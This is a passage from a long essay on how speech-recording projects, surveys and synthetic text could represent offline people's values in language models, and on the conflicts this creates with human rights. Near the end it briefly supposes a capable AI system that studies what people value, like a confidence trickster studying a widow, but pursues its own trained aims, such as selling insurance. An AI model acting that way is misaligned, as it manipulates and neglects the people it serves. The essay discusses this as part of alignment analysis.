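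When people are recorded reading aloud, someone else has chosen the content. The South African sentences came from a farming magazine, a government newspaper, Wikipedia and manuals on keeping goats. In *Africa's AI challenge*, Barker (2026) quotes a description of the Togolese project as a blueprint for asserting "cultural sovereignty". Recordings of supplied sentences may help a country control its own speech software, but they capture little of what the readers think.

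Picture prompts give speakers more freedom to choose what to say. According to *Vaani Benchmark V1.0* (2026), Vaani's speakers each said whatever came to mind about up to 50 pictures, in the language they use at home. Pulikodan and colleagues argue that people are less likely to give answers that make them look good when they describe a picture than when they talk to an interviewer. If so, a remark about a temple or a liquor shop could be more honest than a survey answer. But the target was only 10 to 20 seconds of speech per picture, or 25 to 50 words at a normal speaking rate. To protect privacy, the pictures show no people, so speakers had no weddings, quarrels or children at work to comment on. Reviewers also checked that the speech was relevant to the picture, so they might have rejected a recording in which a woman moved from a picture of a river to the brother who cheated her out of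 her land.

Translation carries over the values of the original. An administrator loads English sentences (median length eight words) into Vavanagi, and volunteers translate them into Hula. The translators' choices reveal something about the language. Reviewers noticed borrowings from Tok Pisin, such as *ketolo* for "kettle", and said that village teenagers often use Tok Pisin with each other. But a model trained on these sentences would mostly learn to say in good Hula what an English speaker had already said.

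The Kenyan recordings come closest to spontaneous speech. In 78% of the hours, contributors answered a question or talked about a picture in their own words, usually for 45 to 65 seconds, which is long enough to give an opinion and a reason for it. But roughly 43% of this unscripted speech was about farming and food, 10% was about everyday situations, and 4% was storytelling. The Kenyan recordings are also monologues, although Semafor calls the African Next Voices recordings "conversations". Transcribers had instructions to reject anything off topic.

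The South African team trained its prompt writers to ask "What is your favourite fruit, and why?" rather than just "What is your favourite fruit?" The same kind of question about a disputed inheritance would record a value and the reasoning behind it. The team also told contributors to avoid personal content. Rules like this protect speakers, but they exclude much of the speech that would show people's values most clearly.

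Kumar and Mukherjee describe how the South African company Lelapa AI turns call-centre conversations in African languages into training data. A customer arguing about a bill probably reveals more about what they consider fair than someone describing a mango does, but only about fairness between customers and companies.

There is good evidence that the recordings help models learn language. Marivate and colleagues measured the word error rate of speech recognition software, which can exceed 100% because it counts extra words the software inserts. For Setswana, the error rate of OpenAI's Whisper model fell from 223% to 13% after training on the new recordings. What speakers are asked to do also affects accuracy. A model trained on an older collection of read sentences had an error rate of 14% on similar sentences and 71% on the new collection, which includes unscripted answers. None of the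 project papers tests whether the recordings change the values a model expresses.

### The scale of the problem

Ten thousand hours is a large collection of speech, but a small amount of text by the standards of pretraining. At 150 words a minute, it contains

10,000 × 60 × 150 = 90 million words

or roughly 0.15 billion tokens. In a training collection of 15 trillion tokens, that is 0.001%.

The speaking rate may be a little high. The average South African clip lasts about 22 seconds and would contain 56 words at that rate, but the median was 17 to 26 words for read clips and 33 to 75 for unscripted ones, depending on the language. But languages such as isiZulu express a lot in each word, so a word may take more tokens. Neither correction would change the result much.

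A model that learns from text can use a recording only if someone has transcribed it. Pulikodan and colleagues have transcripts for 2,043 of Vaani's 31,255 hours, which by the same calculation come to about 31 million tokens, or 0.0002% of the collection. *WAXAL* (2026), a collection of picture descriptions from sub-Saharan Africa and Madagascar, has about 11,760 untranscribed hours. A model can also learn from sound alone, and *SraVaani 1.0* (2026) describes one pretrained on 29,912 hours of Vaani audio without transcripts. That helps software recognise Indian speech, but it doesn't give a text model anything to train on.

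A much bigger share would be expensive. Digital Watch's *New project expands AI access for African languages* reports that a $2.2 million grant supported the first 9,000 hours of African Next Voices, or about $240 an hour. At that rate, the 10 million hours needed to make up 1% of the training collection would cost $2.4 billion. The Hula sentences total about 97,000 words, equivalent to 11 hours of talk.

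For some purposes, recordings are better compared with the existing text in the same language than with the whole collection. Fijian accounts for about one in a million web pages. Ten thousand hours of Fijian speech would be about ten in a million tokens, so it could outweigh the existing Fijian text by roughly ten to one. The recordings could strongly affect a model's answers in Fijian while leaving its answers in English almost unchanged. Recording an offline farmer in Uganda who speaks English would have much less effect, because her words would be added to trillions of others in English.

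### Making a few recordings count

Developers can give a small collection more weight by showing it to the model more often. If the recordings make up a share *s* of the text and the model sees them *k* times as often as everything else, their new share is

*ks* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*s*)

which is close to *ks* when *s* is tiny. At *k* = 100, the 10,000 hours would still be only 0.1%. Developers do sometimes change proportions substantially, as Google did for Indian languages, but heavy repetition can lead a model to memorise passages. Extra weight also multiplies whatever is odd about the sample. A model trained on heavily weighted Kenyan recordings could come to treat farming as the natural subject of any Maasai conversation.

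Post-training is more promising because it can change a model's opinions with much less data. Bhatia and colleagues produced a large shift in opinion with fewer than ten thousand pairs of opposing replies. Ten thousand spoken answers of 55 seconds each would come to about 153 hours, roughly a twentieth of what the Kenyan team recorded. At the Kenyan rate, the speakers would earn about $2,400 in total. A project that asked people what they would tell a neighbour with a sick father could therefore have more effect on a model's values than a hundred times as many hours of picture descriptions.

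That only compares sizes, since nobody has run this experiment with offline speakers. Bhatia and colleagues' pairs were written for the purpose and took clear sides, whereas a spoken answer about a neighbour may digress and contradict itself. The effect could fade with later training, as compassion for animals did in Seawell and colleagues' model. A small group's views could also weaken relative to the majority's, as they did in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

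### Ownership and refusal

The Indian, Kenyan and South African teams published their recordings under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone use them for any purpose, including commercial use, as long as they credit the creators. This helps researchers in poor countries who can't afford to buy data, but it also lets a foreign company build a product from villagers' speech without owing them anything.

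Marivate and colleagues chose this licence for the South African data, but they acknowledge its shortcomings and point to two alternatives. The Nwulite Obodo licence gives users in Africa or other developing countries different terms from users elsewhere, so that benefits can flow back. Under the Esethu licence, licensing income goes towards collecting more data and employing local people.

The Hula community has gone further by keeping control of its whole project, Vavanagi. Olewale and colleagues rank language projects on five levels, from those that consult a community to those that a community starts, designs, runs and governs, and they put Vavanagi on the fifth. The project grew out of a WhatsApp discussion about whether AI could speed up Bible translation. Members who have moved to towns pay into a prize pool for the villagers who do most of the translating. The technology has cost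 less than $20. The community wants translation tools for the market and the media, and its stated aims do not include getting Hula values into a commercial chatbot.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, is the best-known case of a community that keeps control of its recordings. It collected hundreds of hours of people reading aloud in Māori, used them to build its own speech recognition, and declined to give the data to large technology companies. Its licence is based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. The broadcaster looks after the recordings on behalf of the speakers and their descendants, and others may use them only in ways that benefit Māori. The principle behind Māori data governance more generally is that Māori have collective authority over data from and about them. New Zealand schools once punished children for speaking Māori, and those children's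 grandchildren might understandably not want to pay a foreign company for access to the language.

If a community chooses to stay out, its absence from the data is not a fault for others to repair. The absence can still cause coverage error, but a developer who scraped the community's radio archive to reduce that error would improve the estimate by overriding the one preference the community had clearly stated.

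A council or broadcaster that refuses may be speaking for a widow who would love a chatbot that understood her. Outsiders' books about the community also stay in the training data, so the model will still describe the community, but from outsiders' accounts. Many other missing people have never had the chance to refuse. In Kenya, some people distrusted the project or disliked giving an ID number, which is closer to refusing the terms than refusing the idea. Others couldn't take part because they had the wrong phone. It would be dishonest to count all of these as choices, and doing so would give a company with little interest in Maasai speakers an excuse to leave them out.

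Consent also has to come first, because it is hard to withdraw later. A Creative Commons licence can't be revoked for people who already have a copy, and developers have no reliable way to remove one community's influence from a trained model.

### Archives, surveys and synthetic text

Archives already hold recordings of many people who never went online. *Hula* (1965), an entry in PARADISEC's archive of Pacific recordings, is just under 20 minutes long. Its title, "Lexico Stats", suggests a list of basic words for working out how languages are related. Ethnographers have also recorded disputes, life stories and advice to the young, which would be far more useful for learning values. But the speakers answered an outsider's questions, often decades ago, and few could have agreed to have their words used to train a language model. Treating a 1965 recording as the view of today's Hula speakers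 would be like using 1965 American opinion to represent Americans now. The oral histories that the Hula community plans to collect would avoid some of these problems.

Survey interviewers already reach people who are offline, and they can choose respondents so that the sample matches the population. Telephone surveys also reach many offline people, since far more Africans own a phone than use the internet. The survey company GeoPoll conducts hundreds of thousands of phone interviews a year and offers the audio for training AI. Its chief executive, Nick Becker, writes that models trained on this audio consistently do better than those trained on curated voice recordings, but he is selling the data and gives no figures.

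Surveys are good at showing how many people hold each view, but they usually record little of the reasoning behind it. If a father answers "agree", a developer can't tell from that what he would say to his daughter or what would change his mind. Surveys are therefore better for checking a model than for teaching it, unless the interviewer also asks why and records the answer.

Synthetic text is the cheapest substitute for recordings. A developer could give a model two ethnographies of a district and have it write ten thousand conversations in which mothers advise their daughters. Training on these conversations might lead a model that could only describe the district's values to start expressing them, because the conversations turn the books' descriptions into repeated examples of behaviour. Seawell and colleagues' 3,000 texts about compassion for animals were also synthetic.

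But the ten thousand conversations contain no new testimony from the district. Information theory makes the point precisely. Let *V* be the district's values, *K* everything the generating model knows about the district, and *S* the text it writes. If the model has no other source, then

*I*(*V*; *S*) ≤ *I*(*V*; *K*)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. The synthetic text can't reveal more about the district than its sources did. If the ethnographers spoke only to men, the invented mothers will say what men thought mothers said, and they will say it ten thousand times. Their agreement would look like strong evidence to anyone who didn't know where the text came from.

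### The joint commitment on languages

The Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, published in 2026, is the broadest promise so far to collect more data. Its signatories, about 60 in all, want an estimated 3.4 billion people who speak under-represented languages to be able to use AI "in their own language and voice" within five years. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, NVIDIA and the OpenAI Foundation, as well as Karya, Masakhane, Lelapa, the Indian Institute of Science, UNICEF and the World Bank. Meta, which helped to fund African Next Voices, is not a signatory.

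Over the next year, the signatories intend to speed up work in four areas: openly licensed language data, benchmarks that track progress, working tools, and practices that protect privacy, consent and data sovereignty. The text sets no budget, quota of recordings or specific obligations for each signatory. It also doesn't cover what happens when open licences and data sovereignty conflict, as they would if a community such as Te Hiku's wanted its language in the tools but not its recordings in an open collection. The signatories acknowledge that people also need electricity, cheap devices and a connection, but they don't promise to supply them.

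The commitment covers language and voice but not people's values. It warns that poor translation of "content and context" can mislead people, and it calls for local ownership and research, which might help indirectly. But its goal is access, so a woman who asked in Maasai about her sick father would count towards the 3.4 billion even if the model's answer, in perfect Maasai, was to take the job in the capital and hire a carer.

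## When representing a population's views conflicts with human rights

A model that matched local opinion more closely would sometimes give worse answers. In the 2017–2022 round of the World Values Survey, 91% of New Zealanders said it is never justifiable for a man to beat his wife. In Tajikistan 23% said so, and most people chose an answer between "never" and "always". Few people would want a model to follow those proportions when a woman in Tajikistan asks whether her husband is justified in beating her.

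Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) report these figures in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* and argue that, in general, models are more at risk of repeating discriminatory beliefs as they come to represent more cultures. If so, adding text and speech from the missing people carries this risk as well as a benefit.

### Five models and four rights documents

Zhou and colleagues put the survey's questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-3, Qwen and BLOOM, an open model trained on 46 languages. For each of the five parts of WEIRD, they ranked countries once by a measure such as income and once by how closely people's answers matched the model's. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ. Ignoring ties, this is the share of country pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the share that are in opposite orders. A value of 0.25 means about five pairs in eight are in the same order.

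GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM then checked every answer from all five models against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and three regional documents, from the Southeast Asian association ASEAN, the Arab states and Africa. An answer counted as a violation if at least two of the three flagged it as breaking an article. In the table, the first column gives the simple average of the five values of τ, and the others give the percentage of answers counted as violations.

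| Model | Average τ | Universal | ASEAN | Arab | African |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.25 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3 | 0.24 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Qwen | 0.18 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| BLOOM | 0.17 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.2 |

According to the abstract, less WEIRD models such as BLOOM and Qwen were "2% to 4% more likely" to violate human rights. Those figures are the percentage-point gaps between these two models and GPT-4 alone. Qwen did only 0.1 points worse than GPT-3.5 on the Universal Declaration. Llama-3, which is about as WEIRD as GPT-4, did worse than Qwen on all four documents, and BLOOM did better than GPT-3.5 on the three regional documents. So GPT-4 did best, but WEIRDness doesn't predict how the other four compare.

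The gaps are also small. The published percentages differ by multiples of about 0.28 points, which suggests roughly 350 scored answers per model. If so, Qwen gave about seven more violating answers than GPT-4, and BLOOM about 13 more. GPT-4 was probably also the most capable of the five, and weaker models guess more. A model that picked at random from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" would agree with half of all discriminatory statements, even if it hadn't learned those views from any culture.

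Some of the violations are doubtful. GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "fairly often" when asked how often opposition candidates are prevented from running in "this country's elections". This counted as a violation of the right to take part in government, even though reporting an abuse isn't the same as approving of it. Two of the researchers checked 150 answers by hand, with an expert settling disagreements, and found that the judges' verdicts were right 91% of the time. If about 14% of those answers were violations, labelling every answer "not a violation" would have been right 86% of the time.

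The Tajik figures come from people, so the conflict in them is real. But Zhou and colleagues didn't vary any model's training text, so their results can't show that including more people in that text makes a model respect rights less.

*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) compared each of 11 models' answers across eight languages. It used 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, translated from English into the other seven languages, and scored answers from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse). Most models' answers were more accepting of restrictions in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5 averaged 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. A shortage of text can't be the whole explanation, since Chinese has plenty and the effect was generally weaker in Zulu, which has very little. The researchers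 didn't ask Hindi speakers whether they would accept the restrictions.

In every language, what counts as a human rights violation depends on who decides. *UDHRBench* (2026) uses human experts, who annotated all 4,496 answers that four models gave to its 1,124 questions. Their annotations are a firmer basis for identifying violations than votes by models.

### Weighting views by population

The obvious remedy for coverage error is to give everyone's view the same weight, whether or not they write. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call a model distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population do. Surveys could supply the proportions for people who are offline. The best argument for equal weight is the argument for voting. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points out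 that one person, one vote expresses equality, and that a vote can give principles a legitimacy that good reasons alone don't.

A model that matched Tajik opinion would say less than a quarter of the time that beating one's wife is never justifiable. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that the more common a harmful view is, the more often such a model will express it. They also ask which population a general system like ChatGPT should match. If it matched the whole world, about one answer in 830,000 would reflect the views of the 10,000 speakers of Hula. Weighting by population would help Bengali speakers a great deal but would barely help small communities.

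Adding up people's views sometimes doesn't produce a winner. Suppose three equal groups of raters rank three pieces of advice for the woman with a sick father and a job offer in the capital.

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Take the job | Stay | Bring him along |
| B | Stay | Bring him along | Take the job |
| C | Bring him along | Take the job | Stay |

Two-thirds of the raters prefer taking the job to staying, two-thirds prefer staying to bringing him along, and two-thirds prefer bringing him along to taking the job. Whichever option the model advises, most raters prefer another one. The reward scores that best fit these choices are equal for all three options, so the model's advice depends on what people wrote in the web text, as it does when raters are evenly split.

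Halpern (2026) argues in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that training a model on ratings from people who really disagree always combines their preferences, even when developers think of it as estimating a shared human judgement. Economists have proved that any rule for turning individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking must break at least one fairness condition that seems mild.

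### Keeping what nearly everyone accepts

Another of Gabriel's proposals is for models to follow only principles that people already agree on, even if for different reasons. The political philosopher John Rawls called this kind of agreement an "overlapping consensus". One person may support human rights because they believe life is sacred, and another because they think these rights have worked well at limiting harm. Scholars have found justifications for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. If models followed only such shared principles, nobody would be imposing their own values on everyone else.

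However, very few principles might be left. If "nearly everyone" means nearly everyone in each country, even a principle against beating one's wife would fail because of the Tajik figures. Rights that forbid things such as violence have wide support but don't establish what a model should advise. Rights to food, health care and schooling would offer more guidance, but Gabriel notes that they have less support in practice. Samway and colleagues found a similar imbalance in models, which accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than limits on political and civil ones, and people without reliable food or schooling have the most to lose from this.

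People can also agree on the wording of a principle without agreeing on its meaning. Gabriel discusses a 2019 review of 84 documents on AI ethics. The documents converged on principles such as fairness and privacy but differed over what those principles meant. Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented among the documents, so many of the people missing from the web had no part in this consensus either.

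*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests giving up the search for one set of preferences for all humanity and having people agree on norms for each kind of system instead. Nurses and patients in Mumbai might easily agree that a health chatbot shouldn't presume an unmarried woman is having sex, and they don't need New Zealanders to agree with them.

### A floor with room above it

Kazeev and Phan (2026) warn in *Position* that local agreement may endorse harmful values if the parties hold them. Kazeev and Phan would rather set a minimum standard that no preference can override and let models vary above it. Their standard is competence, limited by accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Human rights could serve the same purpose.

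A floor makes most sense when one person's opinion is about what may be done to someone else. A model's advice could reasonably vary on whether a daughter should live near her parents, but not on whether her husband may beat her. Such a floor is compatible with pluralism. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) describes a view on which several incompatible answers can be reasonable while a moral threshold excludes others.

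Someone still has to write the minimum standard of human rights. When the UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration in 1948, the UN had 58 members, and European powers ruled most of Africa. Later regional charters partly make up for this limited representation, though governments wrote those as well.

A minimum standard can also harm the people it is meant to protect. Kazeev and Phan's rules forbid a model to help with bribes, even where bribes are a normal way to get things done. For example, a pension clerk might refuse to open a widow's file without a small payment. The rule may reduce corruption in the long run, but she goes without her pension this month, while a neighbour whose cousin works in the office doesn't need a model's help.

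### Letting the model adapt to each user

A model could instead take its values from each user. Sorensen and colleagues call a model steerable if it can faithfully reflect a requested perspective, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as one form of steerability. Personalisation has a clear advantage over matching a population. In the district where 70% of people think parents should choose a daughter's husband, a woman who disagrees would get advice that fits her own values rather than her neighbours'.

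She might also get advice that never challenges her. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) warns that a user with minority values may end up with "a model that mirrors back whatever the user already believes". It recommends that models state the limits of their own perspective, point out conflicts between values, and change position only when given a good reason.

A more basic objection to personalisation is that people who are offline aren't the users. If a husband asks how to know where his wife is at all times, a personalised model adapts to him rather than to her. The same applies when a nephew asks how to persuade his aunt to move to town. Personalisation works best for decisions that mainly affect the user.

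Each of these approaches can also leave outsiders to choose the questions. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) distinguishes variety in a model's outputs from shared authority over how to frame a problem, which categories to use and how people can appeal. A developer might ask a thousand villagers whether a daughter should leave her sick father, when the villagers want to discuss why the nearest clinic is two hours away.

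### Opinions and interests

A baby has no opinion about vaccines, but a good health system gives the baby's interests full weight. The interests of an adult who has never written anything online can also be given full weight, so that her health, income and safety count as much as anyone else's when a decision affects her. This differs from representing her opinions, which means that the model's output sometimes matches what she would say.

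Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of formulas from economics that can do the second. If *j* is how good an outcome is for one person and *n* is the number of people affected, the overall value is

(sum of *j*^(1−*α*) ÷ *n*)^(1 ÷ (1−*α*))

where a higher *α* gives more weight to people who are worse off. (The formula needs a different form when *α* is exactly 1.) Suppose a pension office can spend its budget on an app, worth 9 to people online and 1 to people offline, or on clerks who visit villages, worth 5 and 4. With 24% of people offline, the results are:

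| *α* | App | Visiting clerks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (simple average) | 7.1 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 4.7 |
| Very large (worst-off only) | 1 | 4 |

People who are offline count in every row, even though nobody has recorded their opinions. But the office needs to estimate how each choice would affect them and to compare one person's gains with another's. Sorensen and colleagues note that such comparisons may not be possible.

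How much extra weight the worst-off should get is a moral question. Gabriel uses Rawls's thought experiment of the veil of ignorance, in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Someone who might turn out to be the widow would be wary of the app. Gabriel tentatively suggests that people in that position might insist that AI benefit the worst-off most. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk abstract that draws on the philosopher John Broome, instead treats fairness as respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength. A widow with no other income has a stronger claim to a quick decision than someone with savings, whether or not either of them has posted anything online.

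A model with largely foreign opinions could therefore still treat offline people fairly in many decisions, and repeating local opinion perfectly wouldn't stop a model from treating some of them very badly. Opinions matter here mainly as evidence of what is good for the people who hold them. An outsider might assume that the woman with the sick father would be better off with a higher salary, but only she can explain how much living near him matters to her.

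### People hidden by a country's average

Suppose 80% of men and 30% of women in some country agree that a husband should always know where his wife is. If there are equal numbers of men and women, 55% of the population agrees. A model that gives the majority's answer represents the country with a view that 70% of its women reject. An ethnic group that makes up 3% of the population has even less influence, because its members can move the national average by at most 3 points.

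The WVS records dissent as well as majority opinion. Zhou and colleagues make this easy to forget when they say that it represents a country's "mainstream views" and name a "most violating country", such as Kenya or Zimbabwe, for each example of a violation. The 23% of Tajikistanis who said that beating a wife is never justifiable belong to the country as much as the rest do, and a woman looking for help might be glad to hear their view.

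*How desirable is alignment between LLMs and linguistically diverse human users?* (2025) describes an earlier comparison of models with survey respondents in Egypt and the United States. The models matched respondents more closely the higher their social class and education. A developer who improved a model's match with Egypt might therefore mostly be representing the country's educated elite more accurately.

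### Preferences formed under deprivation

People's stated views may also reflect how little their circumstances have let them expect. The economist Amartya Sen argued that someone who has lived with misfortune and few opportunities may accept deprivation more easily than someone raised in comfort. Philosophers call preferences formed this way adaptive preferences. Gabriel cites Sen's argument as a reason not to align AI with preferences alone, because the system would then learn from data that reflect entrenched discrimination.

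The philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to women's lives and concluded in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001) that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. Her book chapter with the same title describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but seems to have seen it as part of a woman's lot rather than a violation of her rights. She eventually left, and now helps other battered women report their cases to the police. A survey might have recorded opposite answers from her during the marriage and after it.

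Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, discusses the claim that adaptive preferences discredit preference-based measures of well-being. A defender of such measures can reply that Vasanti never preferred abuse to safety. She put up with the abuse because leaving seemed worse or impossible, and she would have chosen a safe life if someone had offered one. On this reading, her preferences were sound, and it would be a mistake to infer them from what she put up with.

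The idea is also open to abuse. *Amartya Sen as paternalist*, an essay from the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank, accuses Sen of paternalism for doubting that people's choices show their true interests. The charge has some force against a developer in California who dismisses a villager's view as adapted to circumstances whenever the two disagree. People in rich countries also adapt to their circumstances, for example by coming to accept seeing their parents only twice a year.

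It is fairer to ask people about their options as well as their choices. If the woman with the sick father says she would stay, an interviewer can ask what she would do if a trusted relative could nurse him, or if the job were nearby. If she would still stay, that is good evidence that she values caring for him herself. If she would leave at once, a model that learned "daughters here want to stay at home" would have recorded a shortage of carers as a moral belief. Her answers about an imagined life are less reliable than Vasanti's answers about a life she had lived.

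### Missing evidence or missing parties

Why it is wrong to leave people out depends partly on what moral claims are. Moral realists think some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. For a realist, the views of people who are offline are evidence about what is right, so a model trained without those views is missing some of the evidence. *Justice After Identity* (2026) takes a similar position, treating human preferences as evidence for alignment but not as its final standard.

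Asking more people helps only if their judgments are reliable and independent. If each of 101 people has a 60% chance of being right, and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, that falls to about 2%. If they all repeat the same sermon or website, asking 101 people is hardly better than asking one. A realist can therefore strongly want the missing people's testimony, because it comes from lives that the web barely records, and still reject the majority view in Tajikistan.

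Relativists think that moral claims are true only relative to the standards of some society or group. On that view, the beliefs of people missing from the web aren't evidence of any further moral truth. A model that gives American advice in a Malawian village is applying standards the village doesn't share, but it isn't mistaken about morality. A system used by many societies then needs terms that all of them can accept, and people who are offline are missing from that agreement. But relativism doesn't settle who the parties to it are. If a society's standards are whatever most of its members believe, the 23% in Tajikistan are wrong. If they count as a group with its own standards, the model has to apply either theirs or their neighbours'.

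The two readings call for different remedies. A few hundred careful interviews could supply much of the missing evidence, but they wouldn't make the interviewees parties to an agreement, because parties must also be able to refuse. When Te Hiku Media declined to share its recordings, realists lost some evidence, while anyone seeking an agreement learned that one party had refused. In MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), the philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that where people reasonably disagree, the current methods of crowdsourcing, human ratings and written constitutions provide neither enough justification nor enough political legitimacy for a model's controversial answers.

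Gabriel tries to avoid the dispute between moral realists and relativists by calling alignment a political problem rather than a metaphysical one. Even someone who had found the true morality couldn't convince everyone else of it, so people would still need fair terms for living together. But Gabriel also wants any process for choosing principles to account for the possibility of widespread moral error, since people in the past accepted serious injustices as normal. A realist can easily explain what such an error would be. A relativist can say that a society fails to meet its own standards, but can't as easily say that the standards themselves are wrong.

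## Will more general systems inherit the gap?

Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Some researchers expect a superintelligence, which would far surpass people, to follow. If such systems inherit the gaps in today's models, those gaps could do more harm than they do in a chatbot. A society can change its laws when it discovers that it was wrong, and a company can replace a chatbot that gives bad advice, but it might be far harder to correct an AI system that did most of the planning for a whole economy.

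Some advocates for animals argue that general systems will indeed inherit the gaps. Animals are their main subject, but their first example of a group missing from the data is people who have no computer or no time to use one. Such people appear in the text only as far as others care to write about them, and the same is true of every pig. The argument dates from 2024 and has four premises:

1. General systems will grow out of today's language models.
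2. What a model learns in pretraining persists through later training.
3. Considerations that are rare in the training text carry little weight in what a model does.
4. Some groups' experiences are rare in that text or missing from it.

General systems will therefore neglect those groups.

A model can neglect a group even when it can answer questions about that group well. If 99.9% of the text on farm animals were about using them and 0.1% were about their suffering, a model would still answer questions about animal suffering competently. But if a farmer asked how to run his sheds more efficiently, it might never mention the animals' suffering. In the same way, a model designing a booking system for a rural clinic might propose an app, even though it would answer, if asked, that many of the patients have no phone. Most text about booking systems doesn't mention such patients.

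The direct evidence for this is thin. In one conversation, ChatGPT compared an invented animal with another animal as food and didn't mention suffering. It raised suffering in a second conversation, whose prompt mentioned intelligence. These are only two conversations with one chatbot, but Agarwal and colleagues found a similar pattern in their writing experiment, where GPT-4o suggested Christmas until the text mentioned something Indian.

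### Would a little more text change a superintelligence?

The advocates would remedy the gap by adding synthetic text, including text in an animal's voice. One critic accepted for the sake of argument that AGI is near and will grow out of language models, but found it strange that such a simple manipulation could predictably alter a superintelligence's values. The critic thought that removing a concept from the data completely, or introducing a new one, might have some effect, but that adding to a subject the data already cover thoroughly probably wouldn't. The critic also pointed out that a general system would reason privately and store memories, rather than just predict one word after another.

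The reply was that a model, especially before post-training, produces whatever continuation seems most likely, and it learns what is likely only from its training data. Models already tend to continue a passage about murder as if murder were wrong, because nearly all the text treats it that way. People similarly tend to like the food they grew up with and absorb the values they encounter most often. Increasing the share of training data written from animals' perspectives a thousandfold, from 0.0001% to 0.1%, might make a system less likely to ignore vast suffering that it could prevent with little effort.

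A thousandfold increase sounds more impressive than it is. If a model's answers simply followed the proportions in the text, a view that used to appear in one answer in a million would now appear in one in a thousand. The increase matters more if the system reasons at length. Suppose that each step of its reasoning has a one-in-a-thousand chance of raising some consideration, and that the steps are independent. Over 1,000 steps, the chance that the consideration comes up at least once is

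1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

compared with 0.1% if the chance at each step is one in a million. So the private reasoning that the critic saw as a difficulty for the argument could help a rare consideration surface. (Real reasoning steps are far from independent. A system that starts by treating the clinic's problem as a software problem is likely to go on doing so.)

The critic's exception for new concepts also applies to some of the people missing from the web. If a language has only a few thousand pages, one good description of how its speakers divide land among daughters could introduce a rule that appears nowhere else in the data. The same description would do little to change the balance of views in the data on whether children should nurse their parents, because millions of other pages touch on that question.

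### From language models to general systems

The premise that general systems will grow out of language models looks reasonable so far. The most capable general-purpose systems of 2026 are still built around language models, although they also reason before they answer, keep notes and use tools. But a system can grow out of a language model without getting most of its values from web text. Developers now train models heavily on tasks whose results a program can check, such as passing a software test, and the target for that training doesn't come from web pages.

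It is less clear whether values from pretraining persist. In experiments by Christian and colleagues, reward models kept some leanings from pretraining, but in experiments by Seawell and colleagues, compassion for animals faded under later training. A comment on *How should we adapt animal advocacy to near term AGI* suggests that human ratings largely determine the values current models express, so advocates should try to persuade the people who set rating policies. The commenter admits having no idea whether training on these ratings changes a model's actual values or only the ones it expresses, or whether developers will still use it on more powerful systems.

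*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) tests the advocates' remedy more directly. The researchers taught one model compassion for animals with synthetic documents and another with example conversations, then trained both further on ordinary data. They expected values learned from documents to apply more broadly. But the document-trained model saw 5.12 million relevant tokens, about 27 times the other model's 0.19 million, so it would be hard to tell whether any advantage came from the format or the amount of material.

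Some people who build African language technology argue that African developers should train their own models from the start, because adjusting a Western model with local data corrects it only superficially. They acknowledge that few research groups in poorer countries could pay for the computing. The lack of text is as big an obstacle as the lack of money, since a model trained only on the speech that recording projects have collected would at best learn to use the language fluently.

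The gap could also return in new models, even if it did not persist within an existing one, because developers regularly pretrain models from scratch on much the same web data.

### Knowing what people value without acting on it

A general system would probably be much better than today's models at working out what people missing from the web think. It could read every ethnography of a region alongside the survey tables, notice that an anthropologist in 1974 interviewed only men, and correct for that. It could also estimate its own coverage error. Its sources would still limit what it could learn, but if it could make phone calls, it could gather more information by interviewing people.

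Learning what people value would not give a more general system a reason to act on it. A confidence trickster studies what a widow cares about more closely than most of her relatives do, but he uses what he learns for his own aims. How an AI system uses such knowledge also depends on its aims, and its training may have rewarded it for selling insurance or closing support tickets. A system rewarded for accurately predicting public opinion would have good reason to correct for people who are offline, while one rewarded for satisfying its users would have almost none.

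More capable systems are less likely to be ignorant of groups with little text on the web, but almost as likely to neglect them. Developers could prevent this neglect by training systems to give weight to everyone's interests, however little a group has written, as a health service does for babies.

### Several explanations for every choice

A developer might hope to have the system infer values from what people do rather than from their opinions. In inverse reinforcement learning, for example, an observer watches someone's choices and works out the goals that would explain them. This method seems well suited to people who never write anything.

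Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that choices alone can't settle the matter. They split a person into a reward function *R*, which represents what she values, and a planner *p*, which is the way she gets from values to actions. Her behaviour *π* is the result:

*p*(*R*) = *π*

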